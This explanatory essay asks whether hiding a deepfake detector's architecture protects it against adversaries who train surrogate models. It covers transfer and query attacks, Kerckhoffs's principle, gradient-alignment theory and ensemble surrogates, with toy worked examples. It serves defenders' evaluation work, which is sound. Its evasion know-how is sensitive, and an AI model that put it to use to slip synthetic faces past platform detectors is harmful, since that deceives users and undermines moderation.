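# Whether keeping a detector's architecture private protects it from adversaries who have their own models

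## What is a detector, and what can its owner keep secret?

A detector is a trained model that decides whether an input belongs to a class someone wants caught, such as faked photographs, malicious files or machine-written text. An adversary tries to get such inputs past it. Owners often keep a detector's design private to make it harder for adversaries to prepare. An adversary can usually still practise on another model for the same task, either by downloading one or by training one. "The model is private" can mean several different things, and how much protection the secrecy still gives depends a good deal on which facts the owner hides.

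A 17-year-old American invented a congressional candidate named Andrew Walz and made him a Twitter account, using a portrait from a website that serves computer-generated faces. Twitter verified the account. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the portrait through a published detector, which rated it 87% fake. After they altered the picture imperceptibly, the same detector rated it 99% real. They point out that social networks and dating sites might screen every portrait with a detector they never release. Suppose a platform does this.

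### From upload to verdict

When a user uploads a portrait, the platform's software converts it into the fixed format that the detector takes, a step called preprocessing. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that puts fifteen deepfake detectors into one codebase, uses software that finds the face, crops and aligns it, and resizes it to 256 by 256 pixels. A detector in *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses the same pipeline, with a margin around the largest face, and then resizes the picture again to suit its network. Other developers skip the face search. BitMind, a company with a deepfake-detection product, feeds its image detector the whole frame at 384 by 384 pixels (Miyachi and Uys, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, 2026).

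A detector's feature set is the set of properties it measures in those pixels. Some detectors, which Yan and colleagues call naive, let the network find useful features in the raw image by itself. Others add steps that people designed, such as a search for the seam that blending leaves around a pasted face. Still others analyze the image's frequency spectrum, where some generation methods leave regular traces that people can't see.

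The architecture of a detector's network is its design, meaning the kind of network, its layers and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together, the architecture and weights determine how the network behaves. Developers usually start with a backbone, a standard network such as ResNet34 or ViT-B/16 that has already been trained on another task (pretraining), often sorting everyday photographs in the ImageNet collection. They then train it further on real and fake faces. BitMind's image detector combines four backbones with 1.11 billion weights in total. Each backbone produces one number for "real" and one for "fake", and the system takes a weighted average in which two backbones count for a sixth each and the other two for a third each. It then converts the result into a probability that the image is fake.

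That probability is the score. The platform must still choose a threshold and treat any portrait that scores at or above it as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine portraits. Carlini and Farid chose a threshold that would flag 5% of genuine images, a rate they considered high given how rare synthetic images are. If 10,000 of a million uploads were fake, a 5% false-positive rate would flag 49,500 genuine portraits.

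### What "private" can mean

The platform can hide each of these separately:

- the architecture, meaning the backbone or backbones and the way they fit together;
- the weights;
- the training data, including which generators produced the fakes in it;
- the pretraining source, which might be ImageNet, a face-recognition collection or captioned pictures from the web;
- the feature set and the preprocessing;
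- the threshold;
- query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Here the owner can also choose how much to return, a full score or just a verdict.

Miyachi and Uys name their detector's four backbones and describe the pretraining of each, the input sizes and the averaging rule. BitMind serves the detector through an API, which lets other people's software submit images. A company that disclosed the same details and offered an API but withheld the weights could call its model private, and so could a company that published nothing and answered no outside queries.

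Research papers also differ in what they assume an adversary knows, so two "black-box" results may depend on keeping quite different things secret. The usual terms are white-box, for an adversary with full knowledge of the target's architecture and weights, and black-box, for one without it. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives a black-box adversary minimal or no knowledge, though possibly query access. It places gray-box cases in between, such as an adversary who knows the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and Farid assume their black-box adversary knows the general type of detector in use, because they agree with most security engineers that a defence should survive an adversary who knows about it. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of detectors that test how well a generator can reproduce an image, the unknowns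 are the training data and the detection method, and the experiments vary them separately.

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by whether the adversary can query the target, how detailed the target's answers are, and the quality and quantity of the adversary's own data. They also tracked whether ready-trained models for the task were available. They did not sort attacks by the target's architecture. This omission doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, but it means the survey provides little direct evidence about what hiding it achieves.

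An owner who hides a detector's architecture may be hiding a choice from a fairly short public list. Gandhi and Jain (2020) note in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* that deepfake detectors often reuse publicly known architectures. Of the fifteen detectors in the first release of DeepfakeBench, eight use the same backbone, Xception. Those are research detectors, and commercial ones may be more varied.

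### Attacks on the detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. The adversary starts from a fake image *x* that the detector catches and looks for a small change *δ* that brings the score of *x + δ* below the threshold. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) limit *δ* to a change of at most 8 in each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

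The detector that the adversary wants to fool is the target model. What the adversary can do depends on access to it:

- In the white-box setting the adversary holds the target itself and can calculate how every pixel affects the score.
- In the query setting the adversary cannot look inside but can submit images and adjust them according to the answers. NIST separates attacks that use the target's scores from attacks that see only the verdict, and puts the typical cost of recent methods at under 1,000 queries.
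- In the transfer setting the adversary works out the attack on a surrogate model, a different model that the adversary holds in full, and then uses the result on the target. Mamede and colleagues apply this strictly: while making the altered image, their adversary sees neither the target's weights nor any of its answers.

Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks. Some start from a surrogate and refine the result with queries, and others use the target's answers to make the surrogate more like the target.

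Researchers restrict attacks to invisible changes, but real adversaries need not. Carlini and Farid observe that the student behind Andrew Walz didn't need that particular face, because any convincing portrait would have worked. Ordinary resizing and recompression alone often reduce the share of fakes a detector catches by more than ten percentage points. Experiments with tiny perturbations therefore test one demanding kind of evasion, and a detector that withstood it could still fail against simpler ones.

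### Two measures

Most experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of the target's correct judgments that the attack turns into errors. Suppose the platform's detector catches 80 of 100 fake portraits. An adversary then alters all 100, and 20 of the 80 now pass. The attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 fakes that the detector missed originally do not count, because the attack did not cause those errors. But if they still pass, 40 of the 100 fakes now get through, so a detector can be poor even when the attack success rate is low.

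The other common measure is AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive (here, a fake) above a random negative (a genuine image). An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score fakes lower than genuine images. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two genuine portraits score 0.5 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 and 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an attack lowers the fakes' scores to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in only one pair, and the AUC drops to about 0.17.

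*SynthForensics* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic videos of people, defines the same quantity as an area, the integral of the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate. The area covers every possible threshold, so AUC is useful for comparing detectors but less useful for judging one in use. Miyachi and Uys report an AUC of 0.822 for their video detector on fakes that circulated online in 2024. When its threshold is set to flag only 1% of genuine videos as fake, the detector catches 24% of those fakes.

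### Degrees of exposure

*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) makes the fullest attempt to rank what an owner gives away. It distinguishes five levels of exposure, listed here from most to least exposed.

| Exposure level | What outsiders get | What the ranking assumes about adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | Architecture and weights | Anyone determined can hide the traces that the detector relies on |
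| Open access queries | Near-unlimited answers | Anyone determined will eventually find a way past |
| Public untrained model | A full description, without weights | Evasion takes much more effort, because the adversary must first rebuild the detector |
| Controlled access service | Limited queries for approved users | Trusted parties can share results at little cost, unless someone steals or leaks a login |
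| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even knowledge that the detector exists | Deliberate evasion is hardest, though the detector still misses kinds of fake absent from its training |

The order of the second and third rows matters most here. An owner who publishes the architecture but keeps the weights secret and refuses queries counts as less exposed than an owner who hides the architecture but lets anyone test images. Leibowicz and colleagues support this by calculating that an adversary needs on average 1,000 variations of a fake to get one past a detector that is 99.9% accurate. That assumes each variation has an independent chance of passing, which is doubtful for near-copies of one image, and a good query attack does better than chance. The scale as a whole rests on judgement. Its makers did not run attacks, but consulted ten people from media, civil society and industry in three workshop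 sessions and worked through invented characters.

A platform can also unintentionally let users query its detector. If it labels or removes a fake portrait at once, the uploader learns the verdict and can try again. Leibowicz and colleagues treat such fast automatic action as equivalent to open queries. A delayed response that does not identify the offending image reveals less, and using the detector only for internal statistics reveals nothing. So our portrait-screening platform may keep its architecture, weights and data secret and still be near the exposed end of the scale.

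The same work sorts adversaries by their skill at evasion. Novel anti-detection actors invent methods, which takes research knowledge or considerable resources. Determined actors probe detectors and assemble working systems from methods that others invented. Consumer actors use ready-made tools. Less skilled actors can benefit from the work of more skilled ones. In one of the paper's scenarios, a researcher publishes a generator that defeats every public detector, and a student wants to add it to a free video editor, where a propagandist and a school bully could use it without understanding how it works. A secret that would stop the bully working alone gives little protection once someone more capable has built the tool.

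At the end of 2020, Leibowicz and colleagues thought that only actors with research-level resources could rebuild a detector from a published description. That is probably less true now, because Yan and colleagues have since released training code for fifteen detectors in a common format. Someone who couldn't write a detector may well be able to train one using that code.

The adversary worth considering is therefore one who already has models for the task. To measure how much hiding the architecture adds against such an adversary, an experiment has to vary the architecture and hold the other secrets fixed. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) test how well attacks work when the attacker's and defender's models differ in architecture, dataset or both. Mamede and colleagues trained sixty detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two pretraining sources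 and five sets of training data, to compare surrogates that share the target's backbone with those that do not.

The question is how much less often an attack on a detector succeeds when the adversary does not know its architecture than when the adversary does. In both cases, the owner hides the detector's weights and the adversary has other models for the same task. Training data, pretraining, preprocessing and query access are also the same in both cases.

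## Why do security engineers distrust secret designs?

Many security engineers would advise the owner not to count on that difference at all. They use "security through obscurity" as a criticism of systems that rely on an adversary not knowing how they work. The advice comes from cryptography, and detectors differ from ciphers in ways that affect how well it applies.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that set six requirements for a good one. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's introduction to a reprint, lists all six. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key, the secret value they share, without notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget the part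 about changing the key, although it explains how an army can keep using a cipher after losing a device, by issuing new keys. Kerckhoffs admitted that his contemporaries did not agree on either requirement.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system in use. He considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because a cipher's users must expect the enemy to discover how it works eventually.

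Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), list "open design" among eight principles for protection mechanisms (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). They argue that when a mechanism's design is public, many reviewers can examine it without endangering it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. They add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed design secret.

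The case against secret designs therefore rests on three claims: designs leak, a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key, and outside scrutiny finds flaws. These claims don't apply equally well to detectors.

### Will the design leak?

Saltzer and Schroeder limit their point about leaks to widely distributed systems. A detector inside a phone app or an antivirus program is widely distributed, because everyone who installs the program receives a copy. The argument is weaker when a platform that screens portraits keeps its detector on its own servers, because outsiders never receive a copy.

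The argument against secret designs still has some force, because employees change jobs and developers publish their work, as BitMind's did. An adversary can also guess the design. Shannon treats the type of cipher as part of the key, so a codebreaker who does not know which of three types produced a message gives each type a probability.

A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. We can count the possibilities for a hidden architecture in the same way. If an adversary believes that a platform was equally likely to choose any of 16 well-known backbones, hiding the choice adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty, as much as four coin tosses. Real choices are less evenly spread. An adversary who guesses Xception for a detector drawn at random from the first release of DeepfakeBench will be right 53% of the time.

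An owner who invents an unusual architecture can keep it off an adversary's list of likely designs for a while. Shannon considered the equivalent case of a cipher so new that the enemy cannot assign it any probability, and concluded that its users must still expect the enemy to learn of it.

### Do the weights act as a key?

An owner might reply that a detector already meets Kerckhoffs's requirement, with the architecture as the design and the weights as the key. The weights are secret, and the owner can replace them by retraining the detector. Retraining takes more money and work than drawing a new random number, since the owner must pay for a training run, choose a new threshold and recheck the errors, but it takes less than devising a new kind of detector.

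The comparison fails because of where weights come from. In Shannon's definition, the sender draws a key from a set of possible keys. The enemy knows the set and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. The system's secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have drawn. The enemy can draw keys from the same set, but with a good modern cipher and a 128-bit key, each draw has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, and a wrong key is useless.

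Training also involves chance, because the starting values and the order of the examples can vary between runs. But every run trains a model for the same task, often with similar data and the same pretraining. Two runs can produce quite different weights and still misjudge the same altered portraits, because the models have learned to rely on similar features. Suppose the target catches 100 fake portraits. An adversary alters them until its own model accepts them all as real, and 30 of them then also fool the target. Cryptographers would reject a cipher if an independently drawn key could break it 30% of the time.

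Shared weaknesses also make replacing stolen weights less useful than replacing a stolen key. If the owner retrains on the same data, attacks developed on the stolen weights may still work against the new ones.

An experimenter can measure how closely secret weights behave like a cryptographic key. Suppose, using invented figures and holding everything else constant, that an attack succeeds 95% of the time when the adversary has the target's weights, 60% when the adversary trains a surrogate with the same architecture, and 45% when the surrogate has a different architecture. Keeping the weights secret then lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points, and keeping the architecture secret as well lowers it by another 15. If the weights were as good as a cryptographic key, the 60% would be close to zero, and hiding the architecture could prevent almost nothing more.

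### Does outside scrutiny make a detector safer?

Kerckhoffs practised the scrutiny that later engineers recommended. He published weaknesses in the ciphers of his day and denied that this made him a bad citizen, even though a foreign enemy might exploit them.

For a long time the case for open scrutiny rested mainly on experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models scrutiny as a game in which hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report any flaw they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell it. Examining a closed system takes more effort than examining an open one, and a flaw is usually worth more to a bad hacker. Closed systems therefore attract the hackers who expect the largest rewards, and a disproportionate share of those hackers are bad. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, any closed system is more likely than any open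 one to have its flaw found first by a bad hacker. The proof assumes that examining an open system takes no effort for at least a small fraction of good hackers.

Their game stops when someone finds the flaw, and they assume that good hackers' reports lead to repairs. In ordinary software, the repair is often a patch to a few lines of code. Suppose a researcher reports an altered portrait that passes the platform's detector. The owner can add the portrait to the training data, but the weakness is spread across the weights, and a slightly different alteration may pass the retrained model. When an owner cannot properly repair a flaw, it helps less for a good hacker to find it first, and publishing it may help the next attacker more than the owner.

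Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) argues from a formal model that making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. It predates the analysis that Park and Park describe as the first rigorous model of security by obscurity. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* restates Anderson's argument. Suppose a program contains many bugs, and bug *i* has a chance of e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) of surviving *t* random tests. After long testing, the chance that the next test makes the program fail is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose also that hiding the source code makes each bug λ times harder to find. If the program has already been tested in the open, an attacker without the source code succeeds at a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also worked without the source code, they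 did only *t*/λ worth of effective testing, so the attacker's rate is *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), which is *K*/*t* again.

Anderson's result assumes many independent bugs that people find at random and developers fix at once. He used it to identify which departures from those assumptions favour one side, so he did not conclude that openness never matters. Detectors depart from these assumptions in several ways.

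The owner's testers have full access to the detector and outside attackers don't, so the λ handicap applies only to the attackers. This favours secrecy if the owner does the testing. But Anderson expected outsiders to do most of the testing of a commercial program, and a private detector has few outside testers. Someone whose fake portrait gets through has no reason to report it. A detector's errors are also related, since one weakness can let through many fakes.

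Anderson warned that related flaws can make a system brittle, citing the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was fairly obscure for many years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to it. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more and made the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity may have given the banks years without a published attack, but it also left in place weaknesses that more scrutiny might have found earlier.

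### What secrecy can buy

Teams that fight spam and payment fraud commonly keep their rules private. This alone doesn't prove that secrecy works, because companies also hide designs from competitors. Legal scholar Peter Swire's article *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes that motive from security. But there are good arguments for keeping rules private. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a military base, which nobody expects to reveal where its booby traps are.

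Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, points out that "security" means different things to different people. A cryptographer wants a proof that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem such as factoring large numbers. A credit card operator wants the combined cost of fraud and fraud prevention to stay low relative to revenue. A detector's owner is much closer to the card operator. A good cipher is still protected by its key and the hard problem after it is published, whereas a detector has no comparable proof behind it. A platform that cannot stop every fake still benefits from a secret that makes each one more expensive.

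Pavlovic also questions how cryptographers picture the attacker. They have long accepted that attackers have limited computing power, but they still assume that an attacker will find any practical attack that exists. He calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and proposes that designers consider how hard an attack is to discover and build. In his illustration, an attacker and a defender fight over territory and see only some of each other's moves, so much depends on learning about the opponent. He admits that this is a very crude picture of security, and it doesn't show how much any real secret is worth.

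He also observed that an attacker outside a fortress needs only one way in, while the defender must guard them all. Once the attacker is inside, the defender needs to spot only one sign of the attacker, who must hide them all. Similarly, a fake portrait may contain several traces of its origin, and its maker must remove every one if they don't know which ones the platform checks. This is a good reason to hide the feature set or the number of detectors in use. It is a weaker reason to hide the backbone, since two backbones trained on the same pictures may pick up the same traces.

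Saltzer and Schroeder recorded the best argument for secret designs in a footnote. Some people, especially those used to military security, held that a secret design could make breaking in significantly harder and, above all, increase the intruder's risk of being caught. A platform could benefit in this way if adversaries had to experiment on the live detector, since the platform might notice an account that uploads fifty versions of one face. An adversary with a surrogate can do most of that experimenting offline, where the platform can't observe it.

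Swire later tried to say when each side is right. His 2004 article asks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the synopsis on Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from the results. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire uses a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. For a platform, *L* depends largely on how quickly and openly it reacts to a fake. Surrogates complicate this because they let an adversary learn before making any attack the platform could observe.

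The answer to Swire's second question, how much disclosure helps defenders, often favours secrecy for a platform. Disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. A platform that built its own detector can repair it without telling anyone else. Disclosure is more useful when many organizations use the same detector, because each would benefit from hearing about a flaw.

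Secrecy can also delay adversaries. Anderson noted that his result holds only in the long run, and that delays can matter a great deal before then. If an owner replaces a detector every few months to keep up with new generators, a secret that lasts half a year may be enough. But the replacement must have different weaknesses, or adversaries can keep using what they learned about the old one.

### Testing a design and publishing it

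Testing a defence as if the adversary knew its design doesn't require publishing the design, though people often confuse the two. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in a footnote that most people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but that some would still keep its design secret. Kerckhoffs's second requirement is similarly that a system remain secure if the enemy captures it, so an army can choose a cipher that meets this requirement and still try to prevent its capture.

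A platform can therefore test its detector as if the design were fully public while keeping it private. The engineers' criticism applies most strongly to an owner who skips those tests because the design is private. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) recommends evaluating a classifier during its design by measuring how far its performance would fall under the attacks it might meet in use. Its examples include spam filters and network intrusion detectors.

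There are two ways to test a detector against an adversary who knows its design. In the one closest to Kerckhoffs's assumption, the testers get the architecture, the training data and the training method, but not the weights, and they train their own copies. This shows how well the secret weights protect the detector once everything else is known. A stricter test gives them the weights as well. That test is right for a detector that ships inside an app, and sensible for any owner who fears theft.

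A cipher that fails when the enemy knows its design is a bad cipher, and users can switch to a better one, but the owner of a detector with the same weakness may have no better detector available. That detector may still catch fakes from people who don't try to evade it, so keeping it in use can be reasonable. The owner then has to treat secrecy as one of several layers of protection, estimate how much it adds, and plan for the secrecy to fail.

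Publication is a separate decision. Instead of publishing the design, the platform could give outside reviewers the full detector under a confidentiality agreement. This would provide some of the scrutiny that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted without making the design public, although users would have to trust the reviewers' findings.

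## How can an attack built on one model fool another?

Inputs altered to fool one model may also fool another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report of a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, puts the share that do at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Simple algebra explains much of this range and shows where hiding the architecture could make a difference.

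### A linear example

Suppose a detector takes four measurements of an image, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get its score. The target's weights are (2, −1, 0.5, 1). The adversary may move each measurement by up to 0.1 in either direction. A change *δ* alters the score by its inner product with the weights:

2*δ*₁ − *δ*₂ + 0.5*δ*₃ + *δ*₄

An adversary who knows the weights lowers the three measurements with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, so *δ* = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.45, the largest drop any permitted change can produce.

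Another adversary has only a surrogate, with weights (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1). The same rule now gives *δ* = (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the target's score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.35. The surrogate has the wrong sign for the third measurement, so the adversary moves that measurement the wrong way, and the score falls by 0.1 less than it would have with the right sign. The surrogate's errors in the sizes of the weights don't affect *δ*, because under a limit on each measurement the rule uses only their signs. If the surrogate had instead had the wrong sign for the first measurement, the target's score would have fallen by only 0.05.

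Whether the missing 0.1 matters depends on how far above the threshold the fake scores. A fake that scores 0.3 above it gets past the detector under either attack. One that scores 0.4 above it gets past only if the adversary knows the target's weights, and one that scores 0.5 above it is caught either way. Secrecy therefore helps the detector only against fakes that score between 0.35 and 0.45 above the threshold. If the fakes it normally catches were spread evenly from 0 to 1 above the threshold, the adversary who knows the weights would succeed 45% of the time and the one who doesn't would succeed 35% of the time. If those fakes all scored within 0.3 of the threshold, both adversaries would succeed every time, so secrecy would make no difference.

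Real detectors aren't linear, but over a small enough change a network's score behaves almost as if it were. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It is a list with one number for each colour value in the image, giving how fast the score rises as that value rises. For a score *s*,

*s*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *s*(*x*) + *δ* · ∇*s*(*x*).

The gradient, unlike fixed weights, differs from image to image, so a useful surrogate has to resemble the target around each fake. The approximation also gets worse as the change to the image grows, and most attacks take many small steps, recalculating the surrogate's gradient at each one. The formula therefore predicts tendencies better than exact results.

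### Sensitivity, alignment and stability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this reasoning into three measurable quantities. In their main derivation they limit the overall length of *δ* to *ε*, instead of limiting each coordinate. The best attack on the surrogate then points straight along the surrogate's gradient, and it shifts the target's score by about

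*ε* × *S* × *R*.

*S* is the length of the target's gradient and measures the target's sensitivity. *R* is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An adversary who has the target model has *R* = 1, so *R* is the fraction of that adversary's effect that a transferred attack achieves. In the linear example, *S* is 2.5 and *R* is about 0.88.

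Hiding the architecture doesn't change *S*, so it helps only if it leaves the adversary with a worse surrogate. Even then, a low *R* may be enough to fool a sensitive target. If an informed adversary could shift the score by 20 times the distance to the threshold, an attack built on a surrogate with an *R* of just over 0.05 would push the score across it.

The third quantity, *V*, measures how much the surrogate's loss (a number showing how wrong the model is about an input) varies when the adversary retrains it on fresh data of the same kind. If *V* is large, an attack may exploit features that the surrogate learned by chance in one training run and that the target does not share.

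Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, a two-way decision like a detector's. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, without querying the targets. Attacks built on better-aligned surrogates came closer to the success of a white-box attack. Attacks generally transferred better from simpler surrogates, whose training discouraged large weights, than from complex ones of the same type. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. The main findings also held for malicious Android apps, but in both experiments the adversary knew the feature set.

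An attack can fool even a model that has no gradient, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Attacks built on most other models fooled random forests on the digits. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 determined the classification, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted much better on the Android apps, where the attack altered only a few features and so rarely affected every tree.

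Later work also suggests that attacks transfer better from surrogates with a smooth loss. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), adjusting a surrogate to be more like other models also flattened its loss around the altered images, and earlier studies had linked that flatness to better transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that attacks built on robust models transfer better. If that holds for detectors, an owner who publishes a robust model may be giving adversaries a better surrogate for attacking other detectors.

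An experiment that changes alignment directly gives stronger evidence than a correlation between alignment and success, which could have some other cause. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, all with the LeNet design, pushing the gradients of eight pairs to be parallel and those of the other eight to be perpendicular. The median transfer success was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) found the same tendency on colour photographs. Both models in each LeNet pair had the same architecture, so knowing the target's architecture would not have made an attack between the perpendicular ones succeed. However, ordinary training doesn't push models' gradients apart in this way.

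### Why do separately trained models align?

The simplest reason is that both models learn from similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two linear classifiers that were trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s but learned similar weights, because both had to separate the same shapes. Goodfellow adds that adversaries who train on their own data still depend somewhat on luck.

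Training on similar data can also make different kinds of model vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues tested attacks within and between six kinds of classifier, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an input by comparing it with stored examples. Every kind was vulnerable to attacks built on another model of the same kind. Attacks built on one kind could also fool another, though neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods resisted these better than the rest.

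In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues compared models' decision boundaries, the sets of inputs where a model's classification changes. In any given direction, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other, on average, than to the image, so a change that took an image well past one boundary would often take it past the other. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that this was true even of adversarially trained models. Adversaries also had many directions to choose from. For one pair of digit classifiers, the attacks that transferred spanned a 25-dimensional space.

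But Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. So training two models on the same data does not guarantee that attacks will transfer between them.

The models may share patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted alteration to the image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model will also learn patterns that predict the label well but reverse when the image changes slightly.

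To show that models can use patterns that people don't notice, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture imperceptibly until a standard model assigned it to a chosen wrong class. It then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "deer". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new model trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. The figure was 43.7% when every picture of one class got the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The imperceptible alterations must therefore have carried information about the real classes.

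Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures. Five is a small sample, but the result suggests that any model can learn the fragile patterns in the data, and that some architectures learn more of the same patterns as the ResNet-50 than others do. Two deepfake detectors trained on the same generator's output could likewise both rely on the faint traces it leaves.

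This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who deliberately constructed alterations that did not transfer and taught a new model nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and fragile features are entangled, so an alteration that looks like noise may still relate to something a person would recognize.

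Models can also agree because they share pretraining. Two detectors built from the same public weights start with the same features, and further training may change only some of them. In general image classification, this effect is hard to separate from that of shared data, because researchers tend to download both surrogates and targets from the same public libraries. The experiments on deepfake detectors that vary pretraining and architecture separately are better evidence.

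### How can nearly perpendicular gradients be enough?

Direct measurements seem to contradict this. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image classifiers were close to perpendicular. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) likewise reports extremely low cosines between the directions an attack would take against different models. Attacks still transfer between such models.

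An attack can transfer between two models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, largely because images have so many dimensions. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.05 between the models' gradients, though small, is more than 20 times that. If all the entries in both gradients had the same size, it would mean that the gradients had the same sign for 52.5% of the values. The effect of this slight majority, added up over nearly 200,000 values, can be enough to move a fake past a sensitive detector's threshold.

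### Why several surrogates work better than one

An attack built on one surrogate exploits the weaknesses that surrogate shares with the target, but also some that the target doesn't have. With several surrogates, the adversary can look for a change that fools them all. Suppose the adversary in the linear example adds a second surrogate with weights (2.5, −1, 1, −0.5). Its fourth weight has the wrong sign, and an attack built on it alone would lower the target's score by only 0.25. The average of the two surrogates is (2, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25), which has every sign right, so an attack built on the average lowers the score by the full 0.45. Averaging corrects the errors here because the two surrogates are wrong about different measurements. If the second had also been wrong about the third measurement, the average would have been wrong about it too.

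A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose every model's gradient consists of a common part of length 1 and a private part of length 2, with all the private parts perpendicular to the common part and to one another. One surrogate then has an alignment of 0.2 with the target. Averaging *T* surrogates shrinks their private parts to 2/√*T*, and the alignment becomes

1 / √(5 × (1 + 4/*T*)).

The alignment is 0.32 with four surrogates and 0.40 with sixteen. It never reaches 0.45, however many the adversary adds, because the part specific to the target remains unknown. Hiding the weights keeps that part secret. Hiding the architecture as well adds protection only if models of the target's design have more in common with it than other models do.

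*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* introduced the idea of attacking several surrogates at once. In its experiments, some attacks built on four image classifiers transferred almost perfectly to a fifth.

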